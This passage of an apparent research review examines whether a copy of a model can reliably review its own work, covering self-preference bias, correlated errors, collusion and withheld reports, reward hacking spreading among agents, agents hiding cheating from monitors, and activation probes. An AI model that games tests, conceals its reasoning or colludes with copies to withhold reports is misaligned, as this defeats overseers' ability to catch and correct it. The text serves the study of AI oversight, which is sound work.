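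Telling the model who wrote the work had little effect. In a new conversation, the average rating of an unsafe patch usually changed by less than half a point whether the prompt attributed it to the reviewer, to another model or to nobody. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own work in some way, although they did not measure self-recognition directly. Some models also underrated risk in the 200 prepared situations, which they had not produced, so the pattern isn't universal.

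#### Does a fresh instance escape it?

A fresh instance that isn't told whose work it is reviewing escapes self-attribution bias, but this is partly true by definition, because the bias is defined as the difference from a neutral condition in which a fresh instance does the review. A fresh copy could still be too lenient towards its own model's work, and that leniency would not be included in the bias.

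The patch ratings give some independent evidence that the fresh copies weren't especially lenient. The AUROC on the model's own patches was 0.99, which makes much leniency unlikely. Neutral ratings of incorrect patches were also about the same whether the reviewer was the author or another model. But SWE-bench is built from public programming problems, and some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data, which would make mistakes easier to spot than in new code.

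Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes some extra computation, because a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse earlier calculations. They did not test long tasks or condensed summaries like the one in the AISI replay. Mythos 5's answers in that replay got worse as the attack continued, which is another reason to give the reviewer the evidence without the history of pursuing the task.

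### Mistakes that a fresh copy repeats

A new conversation doesn't give a copy any new knowledge. Suppose an agent stores dates in the wrong format. If it does so in one run out of 20, the mistake is a slip, and a fresh copy will probably notice it. If the model has learned that the wrong format is the right one, it will make the mistake in nearly every run, and the copy will approve it nearly every time.

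*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that self-checking helped several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the results varied between models and, for some, with the wording of the request. The study suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but fail to notice that a fluent answer is false. It offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in several ways.

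Shared mistakes also limit what a second reviewer can add. Suppose two reviewers examine 1,000 faulty patches and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 patches (1%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same patches, 100 get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

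$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With both miss rates at 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

| Correlation between misses | Faulty patches that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 | 100 |

The middle two correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Their classifiers read the models' activations to judge whether statements were true, so the correlations are only a rough guide to code review. Exact copies would presumably correlate more strongly than different models from one family, but the study didn't test copies.

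#### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to account for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. With three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match one time in three. Agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the rest, which could lead even models with little in common to choose it.

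Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree in this sense 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

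They used this similarity measure to test whether judges go easier on models that make mistakes like their own. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. Their true accuracies on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. For all nine judges, scores rose with similarity even after an adjustment for the answering model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Self-preference is the narrower case in which a judge overrates its own output.

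Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but the trend is a concern because people rely more on AI reviewers as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not separate the effect of shared training from other causes, such as unstated conventions in the marking scheme and disagreement among the human raters.

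#### Does a reviewer from another family help?

In Gorbett and colleagues' study, choosing a reviewer from another model family reduced the correlation between the two models' errors but hardly changed the share of false statements that both accepted. They tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements. With one type of activation classifier, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

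The formula shows why a reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its independence. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a second reviewer from another model family also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.26, 3.3% of faults go undetected. If the second reviewer is instead from the same family and misses only 5%, with a correlation of 0.36, 2.9% go undetected. A highly capable copy could therefore be more useful than a weaker model from another family, unless the copy's misses overlap with the first reviewer's much more than in this example.

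Lu and colleagues' results are less favourable to copies. They measured how much a reviewer would improve results if the author kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. In the limit, this gain is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

Models gained least from reviewing their own solutions and most from reviewing solutions from other model families. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from reviewing their own. The reviewers saw the problem and the proposed answer, as in Khullar and colleagues' neutral condition, so self-attribution bias doesn't explain the result.

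Part of the difference could be arithmetic. A reviewer might accept 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the author is right 50% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, but if the author is right 90% of the time, it raises accuracy by only 4.5. A strong model reviewing its own work has less room to help because more of the answers are already correct.

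But models that were better at solving problems also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards familiar reasoning. Across pairs of different models, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were reviewing.

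Another possible cause is that the model that wrote the solution has already checked some of its own work. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek-R1 in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks as it goes corrects many of its slips, and the mistakes that remain are the ones its checks tend to miss.

The two studies also set different tasks. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge statements that none of the models had written, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Lu and colleagues had models judge answers that a model had just produced, which is closer to what a copy would do in practice. On that evidence, a reviewer from another family is the safer choice if it is about as capable as the model it reviews.

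#### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Someone who relies on two reviewers usually has no answer key to measure how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each reviewer about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two reviewers each accept both statements, they share a mistake, and we can count it without knowing which statement is true.

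The count is only a minimum. In one of their examples, two reviewers accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100 but also accept the true one in six of those. The check reveals the six contradictions but misses the four pairs in which both reviewers confidently chose the false statement. If reviewers rarely contradicted themselves, the check would find almost nothing, however many false beliefs they shared.

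## Does a copy's accuracy outweigh the risk of favouritism and collusion?

Favouritism and collusion can both let bad work past a reviewer, but only collusion requires intent. A reviewer that finds its own model's style convincing may approve a faulty patch without noticing the fault. A misaligned reviewer that recognises its own model's work might notice the fault and choose not to report it.

Researchers have often measured self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own output. But nobody knows how often a capable reviewer would collude, and a copy's value as a reviewer depends heavily on that rate.

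### Does recognising its own work make a model prefer it?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, provided the first evidence that a model's recognition of its own text is linked to its preference for that text. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, each with a human summary, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise them as well. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a human or another model, and asked it to pick either the better one or the one it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary. They averaged this over both orders because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places, and even GPT-4 reversed 25%.

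The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose too. Across the trained versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with accuracy. Training on one collection of articles also affected the results on the other.

The researchers also swapped the names on the summaries. In one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each then preferred whichever summary carried its own name. The swap made no clear difference in the other collection, or for Llama 2 in either.

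Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial, and the straight line between self-recognition and self-preference has other possible explanations. Both questions asked the model to pick "1" or "2", and training made its choices more confident overall, which could move both scores together. Models trained to pick the longer summary, or the one with more vowels, fell on the same line. A model may also claim to have written whichever text it prefers, as St. Amand and colleagues later found. Panickssery and colleagues did rule out one version of this explanation, in which the trained models recognised their summaries because training had improved them, since judges on average slightly preferred the summaries written before training.

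The experiment also didn't control for quality, and a model that writes better summaries ought to prefer its own. The only sign of unfairness was indirect. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, it would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two numbers would add up to 1. In the experiment, the two models' averages added up to more than 1, so at least one model was overrating its own summaries, but the sum can't show which.

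### Comparing equally bad answers

Later studies tried to separate favouritism from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for instance, measures bias as the score a judge gives its own answer minus the score from "gold" judgments that stand in for the answer's true quality.

Even this can mistake ignorance for favouritism. Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and another model's correct one. It may choose its own only because it can't do the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same problem and asking again. Their measure of self-preference is the difference:

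$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same correct answer. For tasks without a correct answer, such as translation, other models decided which answer was worse.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the methods of four earlier studies, across 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference those methods measured remained. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

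On the two news collections from 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries about half of the vote, and gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more. Without that comparison, the votes for their own summaries would look like strong favouritism. These results are for the ordinary models, so they don't show whether training a model to recognise its own work makes it unfair.

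Some favouritism remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the difference was 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues separate favouritism from a judge's failure to recognise a wrong answer, but that failure still matters for oversight. Their test covers only problems that the judge itself got wrong, which is also the situation whenever a copy reviews one of the model's mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong MMLU answers 62% of the vote. Removing the favouritism would still leave about 43%, because the judge often can't tell that the answer is wrong, and changing how it treats authorship wouldn't fix that.

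#### What is the judge responding to?

Hiding the author's name should stop judges favouring their own work if they do so only when they know who wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Their judges rated models' selections, which leave little room for writing style to influence the score. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. When selections were of equal quality, judges scored those labelled "self" higher and those labelled "other" lower, whoever had actually made them.

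*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank a model gave its own medical answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gave the same answer. Models ranked their own answers higher even when they had no information about who wrote them. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. Models also favoured answers from other models in their family, by about as much as they favoured their own.

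The two results are compatible if favouritism has two sources. A label naming the model can bias a judge directly, and hiding the label removes that bias. A judge may also favour its own model family's writing style, which remains when the label is hidden.

One proposed explanation is that judges like the style because they find it easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with judges that graded answers against a list of criteria, and measured favouritism as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on medical questions. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the favouritism on coding problems, though it may explain most of it on medical questions.

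The same study asked the judges whether they had written each output. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised, and lower for those it didn't. This is the best recent support for the link between recognition and favouritism that Panickssery and colleagues proposed, but it's still uncertain which causes which. The same pattern would appear if judges claimed to have written the programs they liked.

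### Cheating that spreads without a plan

Copies can also start to misbehave together without agreeing to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

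The first 14 of the 17 experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code, where any code that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

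In one experiment, agents cheated about as often whether or not the cheating agent recommended its approach in a team chat (53 of 84 with the message and 54 of 84 without it). An honest agent's warning in the chat lowered the number to 18. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was labelled "accepted", and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Larger groups showed the same pattern. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

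Cheating also spread between models that don't share weights. Vaid showed an accepted cheat to four other OpenAI models and two small open ones, and all of them cheated more often afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one developer's models aren't always the safer choice.

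Copies share whatever makes a model susceptible. If an accepted cheat can change one instance's behaviour, it can probably change every instance's, and a team of copies has no members with a different disposition.

#### The same model as reviewer

One of Vaid's experiments is encouraging for same-model review. A copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, even though the same model, as a worker, nearly always imitated an accepted cheat. However, the cheats were easy to spot in the code, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all of them.

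Catching cheating didn't stop it from spreading. The rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the file would help.

Agents from the same developer can also report one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the grading program, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating.

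The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which agents picked up exploits from one another on a message board. It found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The foundation suggests this is because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How much silence would cancel a copy's advantage?

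Suppose that an honest copy would catch 90% of harmful work, and that a weaker but independent reviewer would catch 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. If the copy withholds a share $w$ of its reports, it catches $0.9(1-w)$ of the harmful work. It does better than the weaker reviewer as long as

$$0.9(1-w) > 0.6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

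A copy could therefore withhold nearly a third of its reports and still catch more than the honest alternative. This margin shrinks quickly as the alternative improves. Against an independent reviewer that catches 80%, the copy loses its advantage once it withholds 11% of its reports.

A developer can also use both reviewers and flag anything that either one objects to. Harmful work then gets through only when both miss it. If the copy is honest and the two reviewers' misses are independent, this happens $0.1 \times 0.4 = 4\%$ of the time.

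| Share of reports the copy withholds | Caught by the copy alone | Caught if either reviewer can object |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 81% | 92% |
| 33% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 45% | 78% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

With both reviewers, the worst-case detection rate is 60% instead of zero. The 96% figure is optimistic because reviewers tend to miss some of the same things. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families, an honest copy and the weaker reviewer would together catch about 92%.

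Adding the weaker reviewer produces more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pieces of work are harmful, and the copy wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable work while the weaker reviewer wrongly flags 5%. The copy alone would produce about 20 false alarms, and the two together about 68. If the copy is honest, the extra 48 false alarms are not worth it, because adding the weaker reviewer catches an average of only 0.6 more harmful pieces. If the copy reports nothing harmful, the weaker reviewer catches six harmful pieces that would otherwise get through. The value of adding the weaker reviewer therefore depends on how likely the copy is to fail.

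The average withholding rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A copy that always withholds a third of its reports catches 60% of the harmful work. A copy with a one-in-three chance of withholding every report has the same average, but it catches either 90% or nothing. Because every instance has the same weights, a disposition to withhold could affect all of them at once. Someone who can tolerate a steady rate of missed cases but not a total failure should require the chance of total withholding to be much lower than one in three.

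### Why an accuracy test may not reveal the withholding

A developer might plant 100 harmful patches to try to measure how often the copy detects a harmful patch but doesn't report it. If the copy reports 90, it may have missed the other ten, or it may have detected all 100 and withheld ten. The score would be the same in both cases because the test records only what the copy reports.

The planted work may also be too different from real work. For example, self-attribution bias may not show up on patches from other sources. And a reviewer that can tell a test from real work might be honest only during the test, which could also explain Claude Opus 5.5's good behaviour in the AISI replay.

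Checking real work avoids these problems but takes a lot of labour when harm is rare. In the example with 10 harmful pieces out of 1,000, an honest copy would miss one, and a copy that withheld a third of its reports would miss four. Either copy would leave about 970 pieces unflagged. A person who inspected 100 of those at random would find an average of 0.1 harmful pieces with the honest copy and 0.4 with the other. Even a person who recognised every harmful piece would most likely find none in either case.

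### For and against same-model review

The case for using a copy depends on its ability to follow the work and on ordinary mistakes being common. The measured favouritism is also small when judges compare equally bad answers. A copy in a new conversation caught nearly all the cheats in Vaid's experiment and nearly all the failing patches in tests by Khullar and colleagues. If most bad work comes from ordinary mistakes, such a copy should catch much of it with little downside.

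However, a copy is least dependable when the model is misaligned, which is when review matters most, because the copy has the same weights and is therefore misaligned too. A trustworthy model's copy is a useful reviewer, but there is little misconduct for it to find. A copy's approval is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't misaligned, however good the copy is at finding bugs.

This second argument doesn't cancel the first, because the two concern different kinds of failure, but it does mean that a copy's success rate at catching bugs shouldn't be treated as its success rate at catching misconduct. Vaid's reviewer complicates the argument a little, because it had the same weights as the agents that cheated and still rejected their cheats. But those agents cheated because of what they had seen, and the reviewer's result would be less reassuring if the weights had caused the cheating.

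### Remedies

Hiding who wrote the work takes little effort and removes the effect of labels, but the medical study suggests that it leaves most of the favouritism in place. Panickssery and colleagues proposed disguising the text itself as well. Stripping comments and renaming variables stopped GPT-5 from reliably picking out its own programs. But a reviewer may need those comments, and rewriting the work could remove the fault the reviewer is supposed to find.

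A reviewer from another family deals with more of the problem, because its weights and stylistic habits are different. A smaller or older model from the same developer may not be different enough, since medical judges favoured models from their whole family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists earlier studies with similar findings, including one that adjusted for the quality of the answers. The outside reviewer still has to be good enough at catching harmful work. In the calculation above, replacing an honest copy with an outside reviewer that catches 60% of harmful work would let four times as much through.

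People can then spend their time where it is most useful, such as on work the two reviewers disagree about. They also need to check a random sample of what both approved, because disagreements can't expose a fault that neither reviewer reports, although a small sample reveals little.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Another approach, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's willingness to report, is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model works. Activations can contain information that a model's answers don't reflect, as the experiments on authorship showed. Vaid used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to look for signs that the model treated cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent with explicit permission to cheat, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw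 the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35.

Developers have begun to combine probes with model reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system in which a model's judgement of another model's work is only one layer. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, a further stage of automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

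Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such probes are becoming more urgent because reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy that reviews a transcript has the same difficulty as any other reader, because the transcript may not contain the reasoning that matters.

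Probes also have weaknesses. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. Vaid cites an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training penalised agents for visible signs of cheating. The agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, two deployed probe systems that it reviewed look for people misusing a model, and neither addresses a misaligned model that learns to evade the probe.

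Outsiders can't run probes on a closed model, so they have to rely on the developer's account of how well these monitors work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.
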